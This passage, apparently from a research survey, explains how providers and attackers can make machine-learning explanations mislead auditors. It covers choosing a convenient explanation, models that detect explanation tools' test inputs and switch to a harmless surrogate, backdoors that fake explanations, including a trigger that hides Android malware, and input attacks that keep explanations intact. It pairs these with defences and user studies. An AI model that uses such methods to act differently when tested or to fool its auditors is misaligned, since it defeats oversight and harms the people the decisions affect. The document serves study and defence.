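If the bank's standard is the fewest changes, it should send the first explanation, which reveals that her sex matters, but it sends the second. When an auditor asks why, the bank replies that it always chooses the explanation with the shortest distance, and the second is slightly closer by that measure. Both standards are common and respectable, but the bank chose between them after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the bank does not disclose its real standard.

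The auditor's chances depend on her access. With full access, she has the code, the data, the stated standard and the random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues simulated this case on the Adult Income data with DiCE, a program that replaces randomly chosen entries in a person's record with values from other people's records until the decision changes. The provider ran it with ten seeds for each person and avoided explanations that involved sex, marital status or family relationship.

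When this provider claimed to choose the closest explanation, an auditor who reran the code on ten people could see that it had not. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor could not detect the false claim from the same ten people, but checking the first 100 people exposed it in eight cases. At that rate, a random sample of ten people would catch the provider 57 percent of the time, and a sample of 28 would catch it 90 percent of the time. Full access therefore helps if the auditor checks dozens of cases. But a provider could also try 200 seeds and disclose only the ten that suit it. Rerunning the code confirms that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but it cannot show whether the provider tried anything else.

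With partial access, the auditor might have the code but not the seeds. She could try to judge from the quality of the explanations whether someone had interfered with them. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between a run that could change any entry and a run that could not change the sensitive ones, and in 25 of them the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first answer it finds, so ruling out some entries can keep it from making pointless changes. An auditor who always suspected the run with more changes would therefore be right at most three times in four, and in practice she would rarely have an unrestricted run for comparison.

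Someone who has only the explanations can almost never prove anything. Hinns and colleagues show that without limits on the provider's models, methods and standards, any explanation might have been the best one available. The main exception is a provider that claims to use a simple model. Suppose it tells women that they needed to earn more than 50,000 euros and men that they needed to earn less. No scorecard that just adds up points for income and sex could produce both explanations, so the provider must have misdescribed its model or its method.

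### Choosing among explanation methods

A provider can also switch to a different explanation program. Programs can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran several counterfactual programs, which look for changes that would reverse a decision, on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 entries, including sex.

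Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much choice this gives a provider. They generated 192,000 explanations from 40 datasets, two kinds of model and 12 explanation methods, ten of them counterfactual. For the average person, at least one counterfactual method left out any given feature more than 99 percent of the time. Including a particular feature was harder, since about 62 percent of features appeared in at least one counterfactual explanation, or about 73 percent when the provider could also use SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors.

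The first figure is less striking than it looks, because counterfactual explanations are short. A single explanation that names 3 of 14 features already leaves out 79 percent of them. The measure also considers features one at a time, while a provider may need to hide sex, race and marital status in the same letter. Brughmans and colleagues give an example where this was possible, a 26-year-old woman whom a model classified as low-income. Two methods changed only her capital gains, while others changed her race or sex. One of the others gave a contradictory result, a man who was both never married and a wife, so not every method gives the provider a usable explanation.

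Methods that score every feature disagree too. Brughmans and colleagues cite a study of text models in which the rankings from six such methods had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another study they cite, 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed said they met such disagreements in their daily work, and the practitioners tended to settle them by using the method they knew best. A provider that picks a method for selfish reasons therefore does not stand out. But a list of scores for all features is harder to exploit than a counterfactual, because a sensitive feature at least appears on it.

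Goethals and colleagues classify what a provider can do. It can interfere early, by altering the training data, the model or the input. It can also leave all of these alone and act only when it produces the explanation, in one of three ways:

- change the technique, for example from a surrogate model to a chart of average effects;
- change the settings or the version of a technique, such as how LIME samples its altered copies;
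- exploit randomness, by rerunning a program until it returns something convenient or by choosing from several answers it offers at once.

Changing the technique from one recipient to the next is the most conspicuous method, because the letters would look different. Changing the settings or rerunning the program doesn't change the format. The provider doesn't need to own the model for any of this, so a contractor who only writes the explanations could do it.

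Hiding discrimination is only one motive for choosing among explanations that could all be true. Goethals and colleagues also describe a provider that gives easy advice to the applicants it wants and tells the others to double their income. Another might tell a job applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation.

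### Partial rules

Choosing which true explanation to give can also protect a trade secret. A rival can copy a model by submitting many invented applications and training its own model on the answers. Explanations speed this up, because each one may reveal how the model treats a whole group of people. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, worry that companies will respond by choosing unreadable models with unfaithful explanations. Their method, Faithful Defense, gives true explanations that reveal as little as possible.

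Faithful Defense works on decision sets, the unordered if-then rules described earlier. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with an income under 5K, and a 19-year-old with a lower income applies. The company could show him that rule, but under Faithful Defense it could instead tell him it refused him because his income is under 5K and he is 20 or younger. The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, but the explanation doesn't reveal how the model treats applicants over 20 with incomes under 5K. If the company's data held 100 people with incomes under 5K and 12 of them were 20 or younger, a rival would learn how the model treats 12 people instead of 100.

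Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of some rule that the applicant meets, even if it adds other conditions. They argue that the company could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older. This would change no decisions, and the longer statement would then be a complete rule of the model.

The method adds conditions that are true of the applicant and make the description fit as few people as possible, up to a limit on length. A fast version repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most people, usually in less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the method reuses it to avoid revealing anything more.

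Zhong and colleagues tested this method on three credit datasets against simulated rivals who could each submit 2,000 applications. The method's explanations covered fewer refused applicants than either the full rules or rules with randomly chosen additions. As a result, the rivals' copies were generally less accurate on the two larger datasets. The advantage was less clear on the smallest, which had 480 records. Everyone in the test data who fitted one of the method's explanations had been refused, as the definition guarantees. With LIME's explanations, between 3 and 20 percent of approved applicants fitted a stated reason for refusal.

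In some tests, the explanations hardly helped a rival. That is good for the company but a bad sign for the applicant, who reads the same text. The 19-year-old could reasonably conclude that his age counted against him and apply again at 21, but the model would refuse him again for the same low income. His explanation has a sufficiency of 100 percent, even though the condition about age is unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues accept part of this drawback by declining to tell applicants which changes would help, because that would disclose which features the model uses.

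Faithful Defense can't remove a concealed feature from a rule, but it still lets a provider hide one in some cases. Under the bank's original rules, an applicant of 63 who earns 15,000 euros is refused for both age and income, but the bank has to give only one reason, so it can leave out age. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons. For Mr Smith, the bank would have to mention age, since only the age rule applies to him, but it could write "over 60 and earning under 30,000 euros". That explanation counts as faithful, yet it wrongly suggests that a higher income would have helped.

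### When selection becomes deception

Honest providers also have to choose which explanations to give. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of counterfactuals may grow exponentially with the number of features, and defends ranking them by relevance and showing the best. Barocas and colleagues add that a complete list would overwhelm people, and that partial disclosure protects trade secrets and makes a model harder to game. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow precise advice, the data change, and the advice may no longer hold once the provider refits its model.

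Under American credit law, lenders select which reasons to give for a refusal. They usually give at most four, though they must not leave out a principal one. The official guidance suggests finding the principal reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, so even a lender that follows the guidance has some choice about which to give.

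The definition of cherry-picking covers only providers that break their own standard, so it excludes a provider that decides in advance never to mention sex. DiCE lets its user list the features that may change, and a user can have a good reason to leave out sex and age, since nobody can act on them. Huang and Grote observe that the features people can change and the features they could object to hardly overlap. A bank that only wants to be helpful would therefore leave sex out of its explanations, as would a bank with something to hide.

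Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, conclude that explanations should aim at understanding rather than practical advice. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision. They describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. In their view, Kenji can have a case even if race was not the main reason for his rejection or the smallest change that would have reversed it. Their test is whether the provider is barred from using the feature and whether the decision depends on it firmly enough to justify a review.

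This is a better test because it depends on what the recipient loses, not on the provider's motives. Mr Smith's bank could still advise him to earn 12,000 euros more, but it would also have to tell him that his age affected the decision. Brevity is a weak excuse for leaving out one sentence. Trade secrecy is a stronger excuse, but here it would hide the fact he could complain about.

Applying the test is harder when a decision depends on a combination of features. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would accept if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. With five such yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. A computer can check them all instantly, but the provider still controls which results it reports. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Mr Smith would need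 only one test, if he thought to ask about his age. The limit matters because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, enough answers would eventually reveal the model.

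## Changing the model or the input so that explanation tools mislead

Mr Smith's bank can choose which true explanation to send because it runs the explanation tool. An auditor can take that choice away by running her own tool, such as LIME or SHAP, on the bank's model. But the tool's results depend on the model's responses, and the bank still controls the model, so it could change the model to make the results misleading. An outsider who controls neither the tool nor the model can try to make the explanation misleading by altering the input.

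Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey groups these attacks by strategy, such as altering inputs, poisoning training data or manipulating models, and also covers attacks on fairness measures. Noppel and Wressnegger's survey, *SoK*, classifies them by what the attacker can alter (the input, the training data, the model or the whole system) and by whether the attacker wants to change the decision, the explanation or both. Noppel's 2026 thesis, which updates *SoK*, also distinguishes three kinds of explanation an attacker may want: the same one for every input, any that is far from the true one, or one calculated from the true one, for example by swapping its most and least important features. Most of the attacks it lists alter inputs or models, and very few alter the training data.

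### Models that recognise a test

Slack and colleagues published the best-known attack on LIME and SHAP in 2020, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The provider combines a biased model b, which it wants to use, with a harmless model ψ, which ignores the concealed feature. A detector d returns 1 for a record that looks real and 0 for one that looks artificial. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, write the combined model as

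e(x) = b(x) if d(x) = 1, and ψ(x) if d(x) = 0

The model makes biased decisions about real applicants but harmless ones about the altered copies of applications that an explanation tool submits. The title refers to the scandal over diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because many of the altered copies they make of a record look artificial. LIME adds random noise to each entry separately, and SHAP replaces some entries with values from a small set of typical records. Both ignore how the entries depend on each other. In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's example, SHAP explains the record of a large house by making copies with the prices of small houses. A provider can run the same tools on its own data, collect the copies, and train the detector to tell them from real records.

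Suppose Mr Smith has worked for the same employer for 31 years. LIME may produce a copy of his record in which he is 25 but has still worked there for 31 years. The bank's detector flags the copy, so the harmless model "refuse if income is under 30,000 euros" is applied to it. If this happens to most of the copies, the outcome will vary with income but not with age. LIME will then report income as the reason for the refusal, despite working as designed.

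Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, measured how well a detector can tell an explainer's altered copies from real records, using data on defendants in Florida, German loan applicants and US communities. The detector was 99 percent accurate with LIME's copies but only 71 to 85 percent accurate with SHAP's, which look more realistic. When the detector mistakes a real applicant for a test, the applicant gets the harmless model's decision instead of the biased one the provider intended. In the German experiment with SHAP, the combined model gave the biased decision to only 83 percent of real applicants.

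### Making the test look real

One defence is to make the copies harder to recognise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators, programs that learn from real records how the entries depend on each other and produce new records that follow the same patterns. For a large house, a good generator would mostly produce high prices. To keep the test fair, they also gave the provider these generators so that it could train its detector on the improved copies.

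The experiments used the same three sources of data: 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants and 1,994 communities. The biased model decided by race or sex alone, so a tool that had not been fooled would rank that feature first. The most effective generator builds records by following paths through randomly grown decision trees. It made LIME much harder to fool on the Florida and German data. SHAP improved less, probably because it still inserts generated values into parts of the original record, and the mixture can look artificial.

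On the communities data, LIME did not become much harder to fool. Many of the 100 columns in that dataset are shares that must add up to a whole, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators missed these constraints and that the detector learned them. Results also varied with the generator, and one based on a neural network made LIME easier to fool than before, which they attribute to poor settings.

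IME, a less common tool, resisted the attack fairly well without any repair. Like SHAP, it estimates Shapley values, but it fills in entries from actual records and averages the results directly instead of fitting a linear model to them.

A provider can make itself harder to catch by using the biased model only when the detector is very sure that a record is real. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried this on the Florida data, the tools ranked race first less often, but the researchers judged that this was still often enough to warn a regulator. This approach also means that fewer real people get the biased decision, so the provider achieves less of what it wanted.

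Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that the repair's new sampling considerably changed LIME's explanations even for models not designed to deceive, but barely changed SHAP's. An auditor also needs realistic records to train a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

Carmichael and Scheirer list several other ways to bring the copies closer to real records. One, CLIME, makes LIME follow constraints that an expert writes by hand, and it works only with categorical data.

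### Catching the switch between models

Carmichael and Scheirer's own method leaves the sampling alone and looks for signs that the provider has switched models. The auditor first submits real records and notes the decisions, most of which come from the biased model. She then runs the explanation tool and compares the decision on each artificial copy with the decisions on the real records most like it. Each copy gets a score

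s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is its distance from nearby real records with the same decision and d_other is its distance from nearby ones with the opposite decision. A low score means that the decision is out of place.

Suppose LIME makes a copy of Mr Smith's application and changes the age to 40. The copy lies at a distance of 1 from similar applicants whom the bank approved and 3 from similar ones it refused. If the bank used its age rule openly, it would approve the copy, giving a score of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the detector flagged the copy, the bank would apply the 30,000-euro rule and refuse it, giving a score of 0.25.

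The auditor judges the model as a whole by comparing the copies' scores with those of real records. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the area between two cumulative curves, which is in effect how much lower the copies score on average. The table shows this gap for honest models and for models that switch.

| Data | LIME, honest | LIME, switching | SHAP, honest | SHAP, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
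| Florida defendants | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German loan applicants | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| US communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 would flag every switching model and no honest one, but with LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor could hardly set it that precisely in advance, and a threshold in that range might fail on a fourth dataset.

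A better-prepared provider could probably choose a harmless model that contradicts the biased one less often. In the Florida and communities experiments, the harmless model decided by one or two columns of random zeros and ones, so it should have contradicted the biased model on about half of all records. LaundryML's surrogate for the census data agreed with the real model 91 percent of the time. A provider that used such a surrogate as its harmless model would leave far fewer contradictions to find. Because the columns were random, the Florida and communities experiments also did not test plausibility. They show that an attacker can keep race from ranking first in an explanation, but nobody would accept a random number as the reason for a prison sentence. The German experiment is closer to a usable deception, because its harmless model used loan payments as a share of income.

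The auditor can also use the scores to repair an explanation. She discards copies with abnormally low scores, generates replacements until she has enough, and runs the tool on the resulting set. In one attack on the Florida data, the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used fell from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31.

Detection needs about 1,000 artificial copies for a stable result, while a full set of explanations would require millions. Needing fewer helps because queries can cost money and sending many at once can alert the provider, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading them out. Their experiments did not cover a provider that switches models only occasionally, which would be harder to catch.

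### Training the decision and the explanation together

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs. Other tools use its internal workings, for example to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel or entry in the input changed slightly. Whoever trains the model can directly shape the results of these calculations.

A dishonest provider can change a model so that explanation tools mislead, without using a trigger in the input. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues trained a modified model that performed about as well as the original but gave a chosen feature, such as sex or race, much less importance in its explanations. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, added a trigger, so that the attacker controls both the decision and the explanation for any input that contains it.

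The training minimises a sum of two errors:

L = (1 − λ) × CE(f(x), y) + λ × D(h(x), r)

CE(f(x), y) measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the wanted label y, and D(h(x), r) measures how far the explanation h(x) is from the wanted explanation r. The attacker sets λ, between 0 and 1, to balance the two. He then carries out these steps:

1. Take a model that already works well, and copy some of its training pictures.
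2. Add the trigger to the copies. Noppel and colleagues mostly used a white square with a black border that covered 1.6 percent of the picture.
3. For ordinary pictures, set y to the correct label and r to the original model's explanation.
4. For pictures with the trigger, set y and r to whatever the attack requires.
5. Train the model further on both kinds of picture.

Many networks are built from functions made of straight-line segments, which makes this kind of attack harder to train. The explanation depends on the slope of the model's output, and training requires calculating how that slope changes, but the slope of a straight line is constant. Noppel and colleagues therefore used a smoothly curved function during training and restored the original afterwards.

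Honest developers use almost the same objective as attackers when they train a model to rely on the object in a picture instead of the background. In his thesis, Noppel warns that this training may change the explanations without changing the model's reasoning.

### A forced explanation, a red herring and full disguise

The settings in step 4 lead to three outcomes. The table gives results for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 91.9 percent accuracy before the attack. The ranges cover three explanation tools and two measures of how much explanations differ.

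| Outcome | Label for triggered pictures | Explanation for triggered pictures | Triggered pictures that got this label | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced explanation | correct | a pattern chosen by the attacker | 82 to 89% | 90.9 to 91.8% |
| Red herring | "automobile" | a chosen pattern, or the opposite of the original | 99.6 to 100% | 91.0 to 92.0% |
| Full disguise | "automobile" | the original model's explanation | 99.8 to 100% | 90.9 to 91.9% |

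With a forced explanation, the network still recognises a dog, but the tool highlights a square in every picture that contains the trigger. Noppel and colleagues also planted four triggers in one network, each producing a different shape. Forced explanations mainly serve to confuse an analyst.

A red herring attack changes the label and draws attention away from the trigger. A square in the explanation would make any analyst suspicious, so Noppel and colleagues also tried a blurry random pattern, which might persuade her that the tool had failed and that she should discard the picture. The success rates in the table cover only the label. The explanations came close to the intended pattern with two of the tools. The simplest tool, which maps the gradient for each pixel, was harder to control and tends to produce isolated specks.

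Under full disguise, the network labels a dog as an automobile, but the tool highlights the same parts of the picture as before. With an ordinary backdoor, the tool tends to highlight the trigger, which reveals the attack. Even with the disguise, a person may notice the mismatch that Vadillo and colleagues warned of, since the word "automobile" appears beside a highlighted dog's head.

Automated checks are easier to deceive. A defence called SentiNet uses an explanation tool to find the area that decided a picture's label, then pastes that area onto clean pictures to check whether their labels change too. With an ordinary backdoor, the area it cut out usually overlapped the trigger, and a classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements recognised triggered pictures with at least 97 percent accuracy. With the disguised backdoor, there was almost no overlap, and the classifier's accuracy fell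 to at most 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### A malware detector that points to innocent features

Noppel and colleagues also attacked a neural network that detects malicious Android apps, using a dataset of 129,728 apps. They used a red herring because full disguise would be useless here: an analyst would see the verdict "harmless" supported by a list of malicious features. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses that rarely appeared in the training data. The addresses don't have to exist, and a malware author can add them to an app without affecting how it runs.

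The network classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. The explanation listed the ten features the network relied on most, and for apps with the trigger, these matched the attacker's chosen list of common, innocent features 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker's list included permission to use the internet and the usual instruction for starting an app. Because the explanation fit the label, an expert might accept both, though Noppel and colleagues did not test the attack on analysts.

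The backdoor left traces in ordinary use. Without the trigger, about 88 percent of the top ten features stayed the same as in the original network. The altered network caught 81 percent of the malware instead of 70, but it raised more false alarms, so the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 66 to 57 percent. A company that kept records of the original's performance could notice the change in performance.

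### Defences against these backdoors

A second explanation tool might expose the deception, because a network trained to mislead one tool usually did not mislead the others, apart from some carry-over between two closely related ones. Noppel and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an attacker who expects several tools could add an error term for each to the training objective. They also found that their attack changed a network's internal numbers more than an ordinary backdoor does. A defender might be able to use this difference, although legitimate retraining can change those numbers too.

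The attacker also needs a lot of control, and is unlikely to succeed by tampering with the training data alone. Noppel's thesis describes a master's project on planting such a backdoor by altering only the training data and leaving the training to the victim. The attack worked in some settings, but the attacker had to adjust every batch of training pictures separately. It failed if the victim fed the batches to the network in a different order or used a different model of graphics card.

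The thesis also introduces composite attacks, which need less control over training. The attacker poisons the data so that a trigger changes the decision. When he later uses the trigger, he slightly alters that input so that the explanation hides the trigger.

### Changing the label and keeping the original reasons

An attacker who alters only the input does not need a backdoor. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) concerns models that classify measurements taken over time, such as heartbeat recordings. An explanation highlights the part of the recording that supposedly decided the result. If an attack changes the label but leaves the same part highlighted, an auditor who checks only for changed explanations will not detect the attack.

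The attacker looks for an altered recording x′ that solves

minimise D(h(x′), A) subject to f(x′) = y′ and |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every point

where y′ is the label he wants and A is the explanation he wants to keep. Each value could move by up to a tenth of the recording's range, which a specialist might notice in a heart trace.

Attacks that care only about the label tend to make small changes everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, one such step spreads importance outside the highlighted stretch by an expected amount of at least

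c × ε × (number of points outside the stretch)

with c a positive constant. The leakage at each point may be tiny, but a long recording has many points, and the explanation ends up smeared across it.

Their method, TSEF, therefore first finds a few connected stretches of the recording that strongly affect both the label and the explanation, and changes only those. It strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them, which changes trends and rhythms instead of adding scattered noise. In one experiment on artificial data, leaving out the search for stretches reduced the share of recordings that got the attacker's chosen label from 79 to 49 percent.

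Wang and colleagues compared TSEF with two main kinds of attack. PGD, a standard method, targets only the label. ADV², from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, targets both the label and the explanation, but it was designed for images, so they adapted it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of recordings that got the label the attacker wanted. The second, from 0 to 1, measures how well the explanation still identified the right stretch of the recording. All results are for TIMEX++, an explanation tool for time series.

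| Data | PGD | ADV² | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, LowVar | 84.6%, 0.258 | 79.5%, 0.617 | 84.8%, 0.845 |
| Artificial, SeqComb-UV | 50.2%, 0.465 | 46.8%, 0.533 | 56.8%, 0.577 |
| Artificial, SeqComb-MV | 74.5%, 0.484 | 73.5%, 0.630 | 78.9%, 0.661 |
| Heartbeats | 94.6%, 0.639 | 93.5%, 0.705 | 95.1%, 0.713 |
| Physical activity | 59.7%, 0.696 | 58.5%, 0.820 | 61.4%, 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | 19.1%, 0.658 | 19.0%, 0.837 | 19.9%, 0.912 |

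TSEF kept the explanation closest to the original on all six datasets and was no less successful at producing the intended label. But its advantage over ADV² was small in several cases, and all three attacks mostly failed on the epilepsy recordings.

The heartbeat result is also less alarming than it looks. When Wang and colleagues added random noise, which seldom produced the wanted label, the explanation scored 0.636. With PGD, a crude attack on the label, it scored 0.639. By this measure PGD damaged the explanation no more than noise did, so TSEF had little damage to hide. The disguise made a real difference on LowVar, where PGD lowered the score to 0.258 while noise left it at 0.786.

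The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and of the explanation tool, and must be able to calculate how small changes to the input affect both. TSEF therefore does not work directly against tools such as LIME. Wang and colleagues leave defences to future work and recommend that anyone testing such a system attack the label and the explanation together.

### The opposite case, a correct label with false reasons

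Other input attacks keep the decision and change only the explanation. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench in the altered photograph, but the explanation highlights the surroundings instead of the bench. They worry that a radiologist might doubt a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the wrong part of the lung is marked.

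The attack barely changed the decisions, with no reported probability moving by more than 0.004. The explanations changed less than the examples suggest. Babadi and Karimipour measured overlap by dividing the number of patches highlighted both before and after the attack by the number highlighted at either time. On the ImageNet collection this ratio was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly two thirds of the highlighted patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k it was between 0.73 and 0.87, so more than four fifths stayed the same.

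Attacks that keep the label need different checks from attacks that change it. An auditor who compares explanations before and after a suspected change might notice an attack that keeps the label but alters the explanation. The auditor would miss an attack that changes the label but keeps the explanation, such as one that relabels a heartbeat recording.

### Why stable explanations can help an attacker

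Many researchers describe an explanation tool as robust if similar inputs get similar explanations. Noppel's thesis puts the published definitions into a common form. A typical one is

if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and F(x) = F(x′), then D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ δ

In words, two nearby inputs with the same decision must have explanations that differ by no more than δ. Dropping the condition F(x) = F(x′) makes the definition stricter, because it then also covers nearby inputs with different decisions. Another version lets explanations differ at most in proportion to the distance between the inputs. Some definitions are too strict to be useful. If everyone with the same decision had to get an identical explanation, a bank could give only one reason for all its refusals. Researchers have used "attributional robustness" for different definitions, so two tools with that label may not offer the same protection.

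None of these definitions rules out full disguise. If an attacker changes the label from "dog" to "automobile", the definition above no longer applies, because the decisions differ. The stricter version still applies, but it requires the explanation to stay close to the original, which is what the attacker wants. Requiring explanations to change whenever the decision does would instead help an attacker who wants the explanation to be as different as possible. Noppel concludes that a defender must decide which kind of attacker to expect.

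He then tested defences against altered inputs, again using small photographs. Without a defence, an attack that changed the label but barely changed the explanation reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. The main defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly despite the attacks.

Three standard versions of this method, which do not account for explanations, raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 0 to more than 40 percent when the attacker targeted only the label. Results were similar when the attacker also preserved the explanation. The three versions completely stopped attacks that kept the label and forced a chosen explanation, though none had been trained on such attacks.

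Noppel also extended each version to include attacks on explanations during training. The extensions took up to about six times as long and mostly protected the networks less well. Their one advantage was higher accuracy on ordinary pictures, usually above 80 percent. Two published methods designed to stabilise explanations, ATEX and CRC, did worst overall and left accuracy below 10 percent against attacks on the label alone.

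Earlier studies often checked only whether an attack changed a network's explanations, a test that a network would pass even if it gave every picture the same explanation. Noppel therefore also compared each defended network's explanations with the original network's. The standard versions' explanations differed only slightly from the original's.

Even with the best defences, the model mislabelled more than half of the attacked pictures, and the attacker could still keep the original explanation. Adversarial training also depends on an honest developer, so it can protect a hospital from a patient or an intruder who alters a scan, but it can't protect Mr Smith from a bank that trained its own model to mislead.

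## Whether people accept the false explanations

Mr Smith's bank has deceived him only if he believes its letter. A few researchers have shown people misleading explanations and recorded their reactions. Most of the experiments described so far measured other things, such as how often a surrogate matched the real model or how high a tool ranked a concealed feature.

### Trust, agreement and detection

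These studies use three measures, and papers often treat one as if it were another:

- stated trust, or what people say about a model when someone asks them;
- agreement, or how often they go along with its decisions;
- detection, or whether they can tell that something is false.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. They warn that trust scores do not show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and accepts them all. Her agreement rate is 100 percent and 90 of her decisions are right, but she has caught none of the errors. She may also have accepted the recommendations without trusting the software, because her employer expects her to follow it.

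The experiments in that review tested whether people detect wrong advice. Mr Smith needs a different skill, which is detecting a false reason for a decision the bank really made.

### What a recipient can compare

Vadillo and colleagues set out what someone can check when they see an input, a decision and an explanation. They write f(x) for the model's decision and h(x) for the person's own, and A_f(x) and A_h(x) for the two explanations. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog. An attack can produce four combinations:

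- The label is "dog", but the tool highlights the background. The decision is right and the explanation is wrong.
- The label is "cat", and the tool highlights something that could pass for a cat's ears. The explanation supports the error, so only a comparison with the picture exposes it.
- The label is "cat", but the tool highlights the dog's muzzle. The explanation fits the picture and contradicts the label.
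- The label is "cat", and the tool highlights a bicycle. Nothing fits, which makes this the hardest combination to get past an observer.

What people notice depends on how much they know.

| Recipient | Example | What the attacker has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise | A loan applicant who does not know the bank's criteria | Nothing, since any combination may pass |
| Medium expertise | Someone who can see dark spots on skin but cannot diagnose them | The explanation must fit the visible features, the decision or both |
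| Partial expertise | Someone who recognises a reptile but not its species | Whatever falls within the person's knowledge |
| High expertise | A specialist | The case must be ambiguous, so that the wrong answer is also defensible |

Experts make mistakes too. If a doctor has misread a scan for which the model's output is correct, an attacker can alter the scan so that the output matches her reading and she sees no mismatch.

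Vadillo and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not test them on people. Their framework compares an explanation with the one a person would have given, not with what the model did. A credit expert might well have refused Mr Smith for low income, so her expertise would not help her notice that the explanation in the bank's letter is false.

### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this kind of deception on 47 law students, 16 of whom reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest at least some familiarity. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use or leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

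Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model the students ought to reject. It predicted whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and it used race and gender but neither of the two favoured facts. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some students for comparison. They also made three surrogate rule sets. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the surrogates, then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

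| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Leaving out race and gender made far more difference than adding the two favoured features.

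The percentages imply groups of about ten, so the headline result, a 9.8-fold increase in trust, compares roughly eight people with one. The effect is still unlikely to be a fluke, because chance would produce a gap as wide as that between 1 in 11 and 7 in 10 less than once in a hundred times. But the study is too small to show whether the true increase is fivefold or fifteenfold.

The conditions also favored the deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani knew what the students wanted to see because they had asked them, although a provider could run the same survey. The surrogates contradicted the real model in fewer than 3 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for LaundryML's surrogate on the Florida data, and the students had no individual decisions to check the rules against. The study also measured only stated trust, and nobody asked the students whether they thought the model used these rules.

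### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Newer experiments test how people react when a language model gives persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. This is closer to an outsider's attack than to the bank's letter, and these experiments have not repeated the bail study.

In Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, the attacker cannot change the model, the question or the answer. The answer is already wrong, and the attacker controls only how the explanation is worded. He might do this by tampering with the instructions that set its style, or by rewriting the text on its way to the user's screen. The measure of success is

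ΔT = average trust in wrong answers with manipulated explanations − average trust in right answers with honest ones

A ΔT of zero means that people trust both equally.

The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice exam questions, with an explanation for each answer. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

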